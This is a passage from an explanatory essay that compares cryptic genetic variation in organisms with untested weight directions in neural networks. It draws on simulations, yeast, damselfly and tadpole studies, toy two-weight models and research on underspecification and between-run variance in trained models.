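where pᵢ is the frequency of the rarer allele of gene i and aᵢ is the effect of one copy of it on the trait. Suppose that in the usual environment 50 genes have an effect of 1 and another 50 have none. Selection has kept the rarer alleles of the 50 effective genes at 1%, while those of the silent genes have drifted up to 20%. Each effective gene contributes about 0.02, so V is about 1.

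Now suppose that the environment changes and reshuffles the effects. Half of the formerly effective genes and half of the formerly silent ones now have an effect of 1, and the rest have none. A new mutation in one of these genes is as likely to affect the trait as before. But each formerly silent gene that now has an effect contributes 0.32 to V, which rises to about 8.5. If only 10 genes from each group had an effect, the organism would be more robust to mutation than it was at the start, but V would still rise to about 3.4. V rises in both cases only because selection had acted on the old effects and not on the new ones.

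The amount released depends on how much the new environment changes the genes' effects. If two effective genes lost their effect and two silent genes gained one, V would rise only to about 1.6. The theory therefore predicts some release under these assumptions, but not how much a particular environment will cause.

In simulated gene networks, untested effects accumulate easily. In 2003 Bergman and Siegal argued that evolutionary capacitance is a general feature of complex gene networks, which would mean that Hsp90 is not a special case. In *Phenotypic plasticity can facilitate adaptive evolution in gene regulatory circuits* (2011), Espinosa-Soto, Martin and Andreas Wagner used a type of network model that Wagner had introduced in 1996. (The 2004 theory is Günter Wagner's.) They let groups of 5,000 circuits with 16 genes each mutate at random, one gene interaction at a time, and kept only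 mutations that left the circuit's normal output unchanged. After each mutation they altered the starting activity of every gene in turn and recorded any new outputs.

After 500 mutations per circuit, these disturbances had produced more than twice as many new outputs as mutations had by changing the normal output directly. Two circuits that differed by one mutation shared over 93% of the outputs they gave when disturbed, so differences between circuits built up slowly. The simulation did not reward circuits for hiding mutations. However, it counted how many different outputs appeared, and that count can be large even if most circuits respond alike to a typical disturbance.

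Iwasaki, Tsuda and Kawata (2013), in *Genetic and environmental factors affecting cryptic variations in gene regulatory networks*, simulated evolving populations of 100,000 individuals, each with a network of 20 genes in the standard setting. They counted the distinct phenotypes in a familiar environment and again in a novel one, and treated the difference as hidden variation. Stronger stabilizing selection reduced the visible share of the genetic variation but did not use up the hidden variation. The amount of hidden variation depended largely on the number of genes in the network. Populations whose members met more environments during their lives accumulated less hidden variation, as expected if each additional environment exposes more gene effects to selection.

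### Tests on living organisms

Gene effects in real organisms depend heavily on the environment. Paaby and Gibson (2016), in *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*, cite a study that located DNA variants affecting gene activity in nematode worms. The effect depended on temperature for 59% of the 308 variants that acted on distant genes and 8% of the 188 that acted on nearby genes. Paaby and Gibson call it conditional neutrality when an allele affects the phenotype in one environment but not in another.

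The largest dataset on this question comes from yeast. In *Dynamic genetic architecture of yeast response to environmental perturbation*, Zan and Carlborg (2020) reanalyzed other researchers' measurements of how 4,390 offspring of a laboratory strain and a vineyard strain grew on 20 media. They found 311 places in the genome where the parents' alleles affected growth on at least one medium. At 307 of these, the size of the effect depended on the medium, and more than half affected growth on only one medium. Genes accounted for 11% to 88% of the differences in growth, depending on the medium.

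Interactions between genes are part of the explanation. In yeast, the allele at one place in the genome determined how strongly several other genes affected growth. On a medium containing indoleacetic acid, heritability (the share of the variation in a trait due to genetic differences) was 0.38 higher among cells with one allele than among cells with the other. The gap was 0.13 on a medium with formamide and 0.06 when the sugar raffinose was the food source. Across all 20 media, those with more active interactions between genes also had more genetic variance. The p-value for this pattern is extremely small, but it is based on 190 pairwise comparisons of the same 20 media, and those comparisons are not independent.

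The yeast results show that the amount of visible genetic variation changes greatly from one environment to another. They do not show that it increases in unfamiliar environments, because the analysis did not treat any medium as the yeast's familiar environment. In addition, the offspring all came from a single cross and carried combinations of alleles that selection had never acted on.

*Natural selection mediated by seasonal time constraints increases the alignment* (Johansson, Watts and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that could separate the effect of novelty from the effect of the conditions themselves. The researchers collected eggs of the damselfly *Lestes sponsa* in northern Sweden and Poland and reared larvae from each region under the day lengths and temperatures of both. Neither group had experienced the other's day lengths for thousands of generations. If novelty released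 hidden variation, families from each region should have differed more from one another under the other region's conditions than under their own.

The total genetic variance of four traits, including body mass and development time, did not increase under the unfamiliar day lengths. Polish larvae tended to vary more in development time under Swedish conditions, but Swedish larvae showed no matching increase under Polish ones. Day length did affect how the traits varied together. Under Swedish conditions, families from both regions that developed slowly also tended to be large, but under Polish conditions development time and size were unrelated. Day length thus changed the pattern of visible variation, but whether it was unfamiliar made no clear difference.

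Johansson and colleagues note that experiments like theirs have limited power to detect subtle differences. They also suggest that selection may still act on the genes that govern the response to day length, or may have until recently, in which case the conditions were less novel than they seemed. But two meta-analyses that they cite had similar results. Wood and Brodie found that novelty had no significant effect on how genetic variation differed between environments. Noble and colleagues found that, overall, organisms expressed about as much genetic variation in novel environments as in ancestral ones. Wood and Brodie thought that their result might reflect the lack of an objective measure of novelty. An average change near zero could also result from increases in some cases and decreases in others.

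Terry, Nesta and colleagues (2026), in *Competition's Role in Shaping Cryptic Genetic Variation*, found such a mixture within one species, the Eastern spadefoot toad. They raised tadpoles from eight clutches of eggs in groups of three (low competition) or eight (high competition). Some ate fish pellets, which stood in for the species' usual diet of detritus, and others ate brine shrimp, a novel food. The table gives the heritability of each trait.

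| Trait | Low competition, usual food | Low competition, shrimp | High competition, usual food | High competition, shrimp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body length | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Gut length | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Jaw muscle area | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Tail depth | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

A shrimp diet raised the heritability of body length, gut length and jaw muscle when competition was high and lowered it when competition was low. Averaging over the two levels of competition would partly cancel out these changes. Terry and colleagues describe tail depth as largely unaffected, although its heritability rose from 0.04 to 0.26 on shrimp under low competition.

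These estimates rest on only eight clutches. Terry and colleagues report a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for every comparison, but they obtained these p-values by comparing sets of 10,000 values simulated from the fitted models. With that many simulated values, almost any difference looks significant, so the p-values are little help in judging whether other clutches would show the same pattern. Heritability is the ratio of genetic to total variation, so it can also rise because other sources of variation shrink.

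### A strong and a weak premise

The argument from organisms to AI systems can start from either of two biological premises. The strong premise is that organisms have an evolved buffer that hides the effects of mutations in general, and that unfamiliar or stressful conditions break it. If so, new environments should regularly release variation in many traits at once. The weak premise is that selection acts on an allele's effects only in the conditions its carriers meet, so its effects elsewhere may be large, small or absent.

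The evidence supports the weak premise. Hsp90 was the best case for the strong premise, but Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues found that it did not generally hide new mutations in yeast. A broken buffer also does not explain why tadpoles varied less on a novel diet under low competition, or why damselflies varied no more under foreign day lengths. Untested effects can account for all these results, as well as Waddington's flies, because they need not be large in every new environment.

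The comparison between neural networks and organisms does not require a counterpart to Hsp90 inside a network if it rests on the weak premise. In the apple sorter with two weights, the difference between the weights goes untested under the white lamps at the first plant, and no mechanism hides it. But the weak premise implies only that networks from different training runs may disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and gives no reason to expect that they usually will. Whether they do depends on what training leaves untested and on whether the networks' outputs on the new inputs depend on it.

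## Selection on a population and gradient descent on one network

Natural selection does not test a gene's effects in unfamiliar environments, and gradient descent similarly does not test some of a network's weights. Gradient descent alone may never move an untested weight, and weight decay will shrink it, whereas mutation keeps changing an untested gene for as long as the population lasts. Ng and Kinjo expect training to eliminate neutral weights. If they are right, trained networks have little hidden variation to release. A model with two weights is simple enough to check this by hand.

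### Two weights under gradient descent

The model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The correct answer is always x₁, so the ideal weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The loss is half the average squared error, and x₁² averages 1 over the training data. Each training run starts with two weights drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5.

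Suppose that x₂ is 0 in every training example. Then w₂ is unused, and without weight decay it keeps its starting value. On new inputs with x₂ = 1, each network's answer is off by its own random w₂. These errors average zero over many runs and have a standard deviation of 0.5, so they are entirely erratic. With weight decay, the errors shrink by the factor (1 − ηλ)ᵗ over t steps. With ηλ at 0.0001, as before, their standard deviation falls to 0.18 after 10,000 steps and eventually to almost zero. Decay gives the right result here only because x₂ is irrelevant. If the correct answer were x₁ + x₂, every network trained with decay would be wrong by 1 at x₂ = 1. Networks trained without it would also be wrong by 1 on average, but by different amounts in different runs.

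Now suppose instead that x₂ equals x₁ in every training example. The two weights are then redundant, because either can do the other's work. Gradient descent brings the sum w₁ + w₂ to 1, and any pair of weights with that sum fits the training data perfectly. As in the apple sorter, the difference d = w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. The variances of the two starting weights add up to 0.5, which gives d a standard deviation of 0.71. With decay, d shrinks toward 0 and both weights approach 0.5. (Decay also holds the sum slightly below 1, at 0.995 if λ is 0.01.)

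The consequences appear when x₂ no longer equals x₁. If x₂ = kx₁, the error is

error = ½(1 − k)(d − 1)x₁

so it grows in proportion to how far k has moved from its training value of 1. The table gives the errors for x₁ = 1 after long training.

| k | Average error, with or without decay | Standard deviation between runs, no decay | Standard deviation between runs, decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
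| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.35 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 |

Weight decay removes all the disagreement between runs but leaves the average error unchanged. At k = −1 the average squared error falls from 1.5 to 1, so the networks improve. But the remaining error is the same in every run, so comparing the networks no longer reveals it.

The apple sorter behaves like this at the second plant, where the yellow lamps give little blue light and k is close to 0. After long training with decay, all ten sorters weight red and blue equally. Each gives a bruise about half its usual score, and they all miss the same faint bruises.

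### Whether training eliminates neutral weights

Ng and Kinjo's claim holds for unused weights after long training with decay. For redundant weights, it holds only in that the difference between runs disappears. The weights themselves remain, because decay favors spreading the same total evenly across them. Decay tends to reduce the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.5 when both weights are 0.5 and 1 when one weight is 1 and the other is 0.

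Engineers also remove weights directly by pruning, which means deleting a network's smallest weights and then training the rest a little more. Suppose they train many copies of the two-weight model without decay and then prune the smaller weight from each. About half of the networks keep w₁ and the other half keep w₂, and further training brings the remaining weight to 1. At x₂ = −x₁, the networks that kept w₁ give the right answer, x₁, and those that kept w₂ give −x₁. Pruning has made the networks simpler and less alike in unfamiliar conditions, raising the standard deviation between runs from 0.71 to 1.

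Other neutral directions have no effect under any conditions. If a network multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, only the product uv affects the output. One training run may end with u = 2 and v = 0.5, and another with u = v = 1, and the two networks will give the same output for every input. This resembles a synonymous mutation, which changes the DNA without changing the protein. Large networks contain many such pairs, so counting all of a network's neutral directions overstates how much hidden variation it could have. Only directions that are neutral on the training data but not on other data can make networks behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

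Some directions are neutral almost everywhere in the training data. Suppose that a small share p of the training examples has x₂ = −x₁ and the rest have x₂ = x₁. The rare examples pull d toward its correct value of 1, while decay pulls it toward 0, and it settles at

d = 2p / (2p + λ)

When λ is 0.01, d reaches 0.95 if one in ten examples is of the rare kind, 0.67 if one in a hundred is, and 0.17 if one in a thousand is. How much a rare situation corrects a weight therefore depends on how often it occurs in training relative to the strength of the decay.

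### The same two weights in an evolving population

Let w₁ and w₂ now be two genes in a population of N organisms. Each organism carries one copy of each gene, and its offspring are clones except for mutations. Selection favors organisms whose two weights add to 1, and x₂ has always equaled x₁ in the environments the population has met, so selection has never acted on d.

A neutral trait like this changes by drift, meaning that some lineages leave more descendants than others by chance. The amount of hidden variation follows from the ages of the lineages. In a population of constant size N, two randomly chosen organisms had their last common ancestor about N generations ago on average. If mutation adds variance V to d in each generation, each of the two lineages has since gathered a variance of about NV, and the difference between the two organisms has a variance of about 2NV. The variance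 among the members of a population is half the variance of the difference between two of them, so

variance of d ≈ NV

If each mutation step changes each weight by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, V is 0.0002. The standard deviation of d is then about 0.45 in a population of 1,000 and 1.4 in a population of 10,000. The real values would be lower, because organisms whose weights add up badly leave few offspring, so their values of d are rarely passed on. Selection on one trait thus reduces variation in a neutral trait in the same genome, as a smaller population would.

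Without new mutations, drift would remove the variation, multiplying the variance by 1 − 1/N on average in each generation. This resembles the shrinkage from weight decay, with 1/N in place of ηλ. But weight decay pulls every network toward d = 0, whereas drift eventually leaves all members of a population with the same arbitrary value of d, which would generally differ between isolated populations.

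Mutation therefore makes the larger difference. The random seed sets each network's starting weights once, and plain gradient descent never adds to the differences between networks along an untested direction. In a population, mutation adds new differences in every generation, and the amount that accumulates depends on population size.

Rare environments, like rare examples in a network's training, may have too little effect to matter. Drift overwhelms selection when the average difference in fitness is much smaller than 1/N. Suppose a bad value of d reduces its carriers' number of offspring by 1%, but only in an environment that occurs once in a thousand generations. The average reduction is 0.00001 per generation. In a population of ten thousand, such a gene drifts almost as if it had no effect, while in a population of several million selection can act on it.

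Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017), in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, describe a simulation by Draghi and Wagner in which each organism consisted of two arrows whose sum had to reach a target point. Mutations changed the lengths of the arrows much more often than their directions. As long as the target stayed in place, the angle between the arrows was arbitrary and selection did not act on it, because many pairs of arrows reach the same point. When the target moved often, the angle evolved to about 90°, which let changes in length alone quickly bring the sum to any new target.

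### How closely mutation and selection follow gradient descent

Despite these differences, simple forms of evolution and gradient descent are mathematically close. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analyzed a procedure that trains a network without calculating any gradient. It adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every weight and calculates how much the loss has changed. It always keeps a change that lowers the loss. If the loss has risen by ΔL, it keeps the change with probability

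e^(−βΔL)

and otherwise restores the old weights. A large β makes the procedure strict. For very small mutations, they showed that the average change in the weights per step is

−(βσ²/2) ∇L

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Around this average there is random noise, equally strong in every direction. The derivation does not require a population, since a single network that mutates and sometimes rejects its mutations is enough.

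Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. In one test, they trained a network with 90 weights by accepting only changes that did not raise the loss. The average weights over 1,000 runs were close to those from gradient descent, with some discrepancy among the largest weights. An average over 100 runs also matched gradient descent for a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights. When they used a looser rule that sometimes accepted changes that raised the loss, single runs differed greatly from the gradient-descent path, and only their average followed it.

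They conclude that the two methods produce the same networks and that these will generalize equally well. This applies to the average over runs, but anyone who uses a network uses the result of a single run. The two-weight model shows what the average conceals. Let T be the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate βσ²/2, so that T measures how far training has progressed. Under gradient descent, d stays at its starting value. Under mutation with the acceptance rule above, the average of d also stays there, but each run performs a random walk, and the variance of d among runs with the same starting weights grows as

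4T / β

With β at 1,000, the sum of the weights stays within about 0.03 of 1, while the standard deviation of d reaches 0.14 at T = 5, 0.45 at T = 50 and 1.4 at T = 500. The formula does not contain σ, so smaller mutations do not reduce this spread. But under the strictest version of the rule, which rejects every change that raises the loss, smaller mutations do reduce how far the weights wander while moving a given distance downhill.

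In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which is also noisy because each step uses the gradient on a small random batch of training examples. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, credit this batch noise with helping networks to generalize, and they derive their own equivalence between evolutionary algorithms and stochastic gradient descent in a limiting case. But batch noise and mutation act differently on untested weights. In the two-weight model, every training example with x₂ = x₁ pushes both weights by the same amount, so any batch of such examples does too, and their difference d never changes. Mutation changes each weight independently, so it changes d as readily as it changes the sum.

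In *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (2026), Whitelam extends the analysis to something closer to a population. A parent network produces M mutated offspring, and the best of them replaces the parent if it is at least as good. For small mutations this procedure too follows the gradient on average, with steps whose average length does not depend on the gradient's steepness. With 100 offspring it moves about six times as far per generation as with one, at the cost of calculating the loss 100 times as often. Across the gradient, each weight varies with a variance per generation of

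σ²(1 − 2⁻ᴹ)

The factor in brackets is the probability that at least one offspring improves on the parent. It is one half for a single offspring and nearly 1 for ten or more, so having more offspring does not reduce drift in the untested weights.

This sideways noise slows the algorithm down. Classical theory predicted that it would be slower than gradient descent in proportion to the number of weights, which would make evolution hopeless for large networks. Whitelam finds that the slowdown for M = 1 is instead

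2π (λ₁ + λ₂ + … ) / λₘₐₓ

Here each λₖ is the curvature of the loss along one direction, meaning how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum in that direction. It is unrelated to the strength of weight decay. If a million directions are all equally curved, the formula gives a slowdown by a factor of about six million. In real networks, most curvatures are close to zero and a few are large. Measurements suggest that the k-th largest is roughly proportional to 1/kᵃ, with a between 0.8 and 1.3. At a = 1.3, a network with a million weights would train only about 25 times more slowly than under gradient descent. Whitelam calls this a scaling argument, not a proof, because it assumes positive, constant curvatures, which real networks need not have.

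Mutations along the nearly flat directions barely change the loss, so they contribute little to the slowdown and selection does little to remove them. This flatness lets mutation and selection train a large network, but it also lets most combinations of the network's weights drift. Some of these directions will be like u and v, with no effect on the output for any input. The curvatures describe the loss only on the training data, so they cannot distinguish these directions from ones that matter under distribution shift.

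Engineers sometimes use a method called evolution strategies, which makes many slightly altered copies of a network, scores each copy, and moves the weights toward the alterations that scored well. Whitelam cites gradient-free methods of this general kind that have trained networks with ten million and a billion weights. The method estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the average loss of the altered copies. Smoothing can act as weight decay. In the model that multiplies its input by u and then by v, with a correct product of 1, the smoothed loss is

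½(uv − 1)² + ½σ²(u² + v²) + a constant

and the middle term is exactly the penalty that corresponds to weight decay with λ = σ². In the model with w₁ and w₂, however, smoothing adds only a constant, so it never pulls d toward 0. Since the number of copies is finite, random errors in the estimated gradient will also push d around. A designer who replaced gradient descent with evolution strategies and left out weight decay would thus add some differences between runs that gradient descent would not have produced.

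None of these results fully describes natural populations. They assume a fixed loss and weights that can change by arbitrarily small amounts, but genomes change in discrete steps, and an organism's fitness depends on its competitors and on changing conditions. Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated evolutionary schemes, such as those that also change a network's structure, do not correspond to simple gradient descent.

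Selection can also shape the effects of mutations, which the small-mutation analysis leaves out. Huizinga and colleagues report that simulations have rarely produced canalization despite many attempts. They found it in Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Each picture's genome was a small network that calculated the brightness of each pixel from its position. After many generations, single mutations in some lineages changed a sensible feature of a picture, such as one part of an object, without changing the rest. Mutations had come to produce mostly the kinds of change that the genomes' ancestors had often undergone.

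Picbreeder had no target picture, and its users had different tastes. Huizinga and colleagues suggest that the lack of a goal may be necessary for such structure to evolve. However, they compare one system without a goal to simulations that differ from it in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. They also mention a simulation by Kouvaris and colleagues that produced a simpler form of canalization while the environment alternated between a few goals, though only under fairly strict conditions. Ordinary training on a fixed loss is more like the simulations that have rarely produced canalization than like Picbreeder, so there is little reason to expect it to give networks an evolved kind of buffering unless designers train for it.

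### Whether the learning rule or the supply of solutions decides

The learning rule might matter much less than these comparisons suggest. The volume hypothesis, which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, holds that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more space than those that do not. If so, gradient descent and natural selection would both find good settings mainly because there are so many of them. Frank's argument that evolution finds large regions more easily relies on a related idea.

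One way to test whether the learning rule matters is to train without one. Guess-and-check draws all the weights at random, tests whether the network fits the training data, and repeats until one does. In the two-weight model with x₂ = x₁, about one draw in 240 has a sum within 0.01 of 1. The sum of two independent bell-curve weights is independent of their difference d, so d still has a standard deviation of 0.71 among the successful draws, the same as after gradient descent without decay. In this model, the spread in the untested direction depends on weight decay but not on the learning rule.

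Guess-and-check can work well because random weights do not produce random behavior. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, review evidence that networks with randomly drawn weights compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. Suppose that one draw in a million yields a network that judges apples correctly. Guess-and-check will then try about a million networks before it finds a correct one. A network that is wrong about 10% of apples has a probability of 0.9¹⁷⁵, or about one in a hundred million, of fitting 175 random photographs. Even if every earlier network is wrong about only 10% of apples, the chance that one of them passes by luck is about 1%. The number of photographs the company needs grows only with the logarithm of the correct network's rarity among random draws.

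This reasoning protects against mistakes that the photographs could reveal. A network that errs only under yellow lamps fits every photograph from the first plant, so adding more of them does not make it less likely to pass. Pakman and colleagues similarly note that "generalizing well" depends on the test data as well as the training data. Whether good solutions take up more space than bad ones may therefore depend on whether the networks are tested on held-out photographs or at the second plant.

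Experiments have given mixed results even for held-out data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) estimated how often stochastic gradient descent finds each function that fits the training data, and compared this with how likely random weights are to produce that function, given that they fit the data. The two correlated strongly, and the paper concludes that stochastic gradient descent is "not itself the primary source of inductive bias", meaning the tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. The paper also describes smaller effects that depend on the training method. Pakman and colleagues caution that the theoretical case for this agreement assumes infinitely wide networks and does not directly apply to practical ones.

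Chiang and colleagues reported that guess-and-check generalized about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024) attributed this to how the earlier experiments set the starting weights and scaled the loss, and in their own experiments guess-and-check did worse than gradient descent. However, they used at most 32 training examples, because the number of random draws needed grows quickly with dataset size. For larger datasets, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a technique from molecular simulation to estimate how much space different solutions occupy. In many of their models, the most common solutions generalized as well as or better than those from carefully tuned gradient descent, although in one example this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

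Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the conflict. They studied networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks was finite, though too large to list. Their program moved randomly through these networks, typically flipping three to nine weights at a time. As it went, it estimated how many networks had each combination of training and test accuracy, and it favored moves to combinations with low estimates. This let it reach networks too rare for guess-and-check ever to find. Among the networks that classified every training image correctly, the most common test accuracy is the one that guess-and-check would almost certainly obtain.

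They compared this accuracy with that of gradient descent for three network designs with about 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, on images of handwritten digits and of clothing, with 30, 300 and 600 training images. The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the number of training images grew. A plausible reason is that more images leave fewer relevant directions untested, so the choice of learning rule matters less. But 600 images is few by current standards, weights of ±1 are unusual, and the test images resembled the training images. The trend therefore need not continue under distribution shift, where even a very large training set may leave some directions untested.

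The space that a solution occupies also depends on the training data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes solutions that generalize well even though they take up little space, and argues that adding data changes which solutions are large. In the two-weight model, every pair of weights on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits the original data, but only one of these pairs is correct. Once the data include some examples with x₂ = −x₁, only the correct pair fits, so every method that fits the data finds it.

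Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, come closest to testing what happens in directions that the training data leave open. They studied a simplified mathematical model of a neural network, which multiplies several matrices of weights together to reconstruct a hidden table of numbers. The table has low rank, meaning that a few underlying factors explain all its entries, as when a few tastes explain all of viewers' ratings of films. Each training example gives one weighted sum of the table's entries, and there are fewer examples than entries, which means that many different tables fit them. Alexander and colleagues measured the error only on weighted sums that the training examples do not determine.

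Alexander and colleagues proved that, for several kinds of network, guess-and-check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the training data. The entries of a very wide random product behave almost like independent random numbers, so knowing the measured sums doesn't help predict the unmeasured ones, just as knowing w₁ + w₂ doesn't help predict w₁ − w₂. Other researchers had already proved that gradient descent generalizes well in such problems, and Alexander and colleagues believe theirs is the first formal proof that guess-and-check can be worse. But they also proved that guess-and-check improves as the number of matrices grows, until it reconstructs the table perfectly. Products of many random matrices tend to be dominated by one pattern, which makes low-rank tables common among the random draws. The proof of this improvement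 covers only networks without the fixed rule that ordinary layers apply after the addition.

In their experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth. It started from small random weights, which matter for the same reason as weight decay. If the starting weights in the two-weight model have a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.5, the standard deviation of d is 0.014, and all runs end close to w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 even without decay. In the reconstruction problem, small starting weights favor low-rank tables, which leads to the right answer because the hidden table has low rank. In the two-weight model, the same preference leads every run to equal weights, although the correct answer uses only x₁.

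## One trained model and a population of individuals

Waddington applied heat shock to thousands of flies with different genes, whereas a company that copies one trained model gives all its customers the same individual. If his flies had been genetically identical, some might still have lost their crossveins by chance, but he could not have bred a crossveinless line from them because they would have had no genetic differences to pass on. The counterpart of his population is the set of models that one training procedure could produce with different random seeds, most of which are never trained.

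### Variance between runs and within one model

Suppose that a developer trains ten models with different seeds, gives each of them the same unfamiliar task many times, and counts failures in 30% of all attempts. Let pᵣ be the probability that the model from run r fails, and p̄ the average of these probabilities. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the total variance of the outcome is p̄(1 − p̄), which splits into two parts:

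p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (pᵣ − p̄)² + average of pᵣ(1 − pᵣ)

The total variance is the sum of the between-run variance and the mean within-model variance. If the failure rate is 30%, the total is 0.21, however it is divided between the two.

| How the ten models behave | Between-run variance | Mean within-model variance |
|---|---|---|
| Three always fail, seven never do | 0.21 | 0 |
| Five fail half the time, five fail 10% of the time | 0.04 | 0.17 |
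| All ten fail 30% of the time | 0 | 0.21 |

Suppose 1,000 customers each try the task once. If three in ten models always fail and every customer has a separately trained model, about 300 customers will see a failure, with a standard deviation of 14. If they all have copies of one model, there is a 30% chance that it fails for all of them and a 70% chance that it fails for none. The expected number is still 300, but the standard deviation is 458. In the bottom row of the table, every attempt is a fresh draw, so about 300 customers will see a failure whether or not they share a model.

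Copying therefore changes what between-run variance means. The average squared error of an output f with correct answer y, which earlier had two parts, gains a third when each model also varies between attempts:

average of (f − y)² = (average of f − y)² + between-run variance + mean within-model variance

The first term on the right is the squared bias of the training procedure, the part of the error that remains after averaging over all runs. A single trained model also has a bias, the distance between its average output and the correct one. The average of the individual models' squared biases equals the sum of the first two terms, so variance between training runs becomes part of the fixed bias of the model a developer releases. For example, if three models in ten always fail and the other seven never do, the first two terms are 0.09 and 0.21. Their sum, 0.30, is the average of three squared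 biases of 1 and seven of 0.

Testing the deployed model repeatedly therefore cannot reveal between-run variance, which shows up when the developer trains the model again. A new version trained on the same data with a different seed may fail at a task the old version always handled, even though the two have the same score on held-out data.

### Underspecification

Researchers had already studied sets of models that do equally well on held-out data, under names such as "Rashomon sets" and "predictive multiplicity", when D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) published the founding study of underspecification, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They asked what happens when someone uses such models in conditions that differ from those of their training.

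The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model, in which β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 1.2 per day and D is 1 day, and also if β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days. But at the peak, about 1.5% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 30% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data by gradient descent, the predicted course of the epidemic depended on the starting value of D. Early data don't determine D, just as the first plant's photographs don't determine the balance between the apple sorter's two weights.

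D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from structural failure. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink may reflect information that the rest of the photograph lacks, so a network that ignores it would do worse on held-out photographs. Training therefore favors using the ink, and every run should fail in the same way on unmarked skin. In an underspecified problem, a network with the right behavior would score just as well on held-out data as one with the wrong behavior, but nothing in the training data favors it, so separate runs fail in different ways.

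The contrast suggests retraining the network with another seed to see whether the failure changes. A change is good evidence of underspecification, but the training problem can be underspecified even if the failure stays the same. With weight decay, for example, every run of the two-weight model ends at the same wrong weights, although the correct weights fit the training data perfectly. D'Amour and colleagues accordingly describe their method, which retrains models with small changes such as a new seed, as a conservative indicator of underspecification.

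One of their examples comes from human genetics. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Neighboring variants are often so closely correlated that researchers keep only one from each cluster, and which one they keep hardly affects the score's accuracy in the population used for training. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure from the UK Biobank, a large health database, each using different variants to represent the clusters. All of them performed about equally well on British test subjects, but their performance varied far more on subjects whom the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the two results was 0.135, where 1 means the same order in both groups and 0 means unrelated orders. Knowing which score did best on the British subjects was therefore almost no help in choosing one for the non-British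 subjects. The score that used the standard rule for picking variants did slightly better than the other scores on the British subjects and no better on the rest. The scores differ in their choice of variants rather than in a random seed, but that choice is just as arbitrary with respect to the training data.

Their theoretical example is a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx)

where σ is a fixed rule like the one in the apple sorter's layers. The weights W stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only θ. D'Amour and colleagues let the numbers of inputs, neurons and training examples all grow in proportion. In the limit, two networks with independent draws of W have the same held-out error, yet their outputs are almost as unlike each other as that error allows. For any one network there is also a small fixed shift which, added to every input, roughly triples its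 error and leaves the error of an independently drawn network almost unchanged.

Finding that shift requires knowing W, so the result does not show that ordinary changes of environment will have the same effect. It matters more for security, because someone who finds the weak point of one copy has found it in every copy, whereas separately trained networks would each have a different one.

To test practical networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 separate times on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They also fine-tuned (further trained) BiT, a larger network already trained on another image collection, 30 separate times on ImageNet. They then tested all 80 networks on ImageNet photographs with severe artificial damage and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average percentage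 of correct answers and the standard deviation between runs.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The spread between runs grew on every unfamiliar test, by a factor of about 20 for ResNet-50 on pixelated images and about 2 on ObjectNet. A run's held-out accuracy did not reliably predict its performance on the damaged images. Scale did not remove the spread, since BiT's runs differed more than ResNet-50's on images with altered contrast.

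But the loss of accuracy that all runs share is much larger than the differences between seeds. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 run's accuracy by 56 percentage points, while the standard deviation across runs was 2.4 points. If the 50 accuracies follow a bell curve, even the best run got only about 25% of the pixelated images right.

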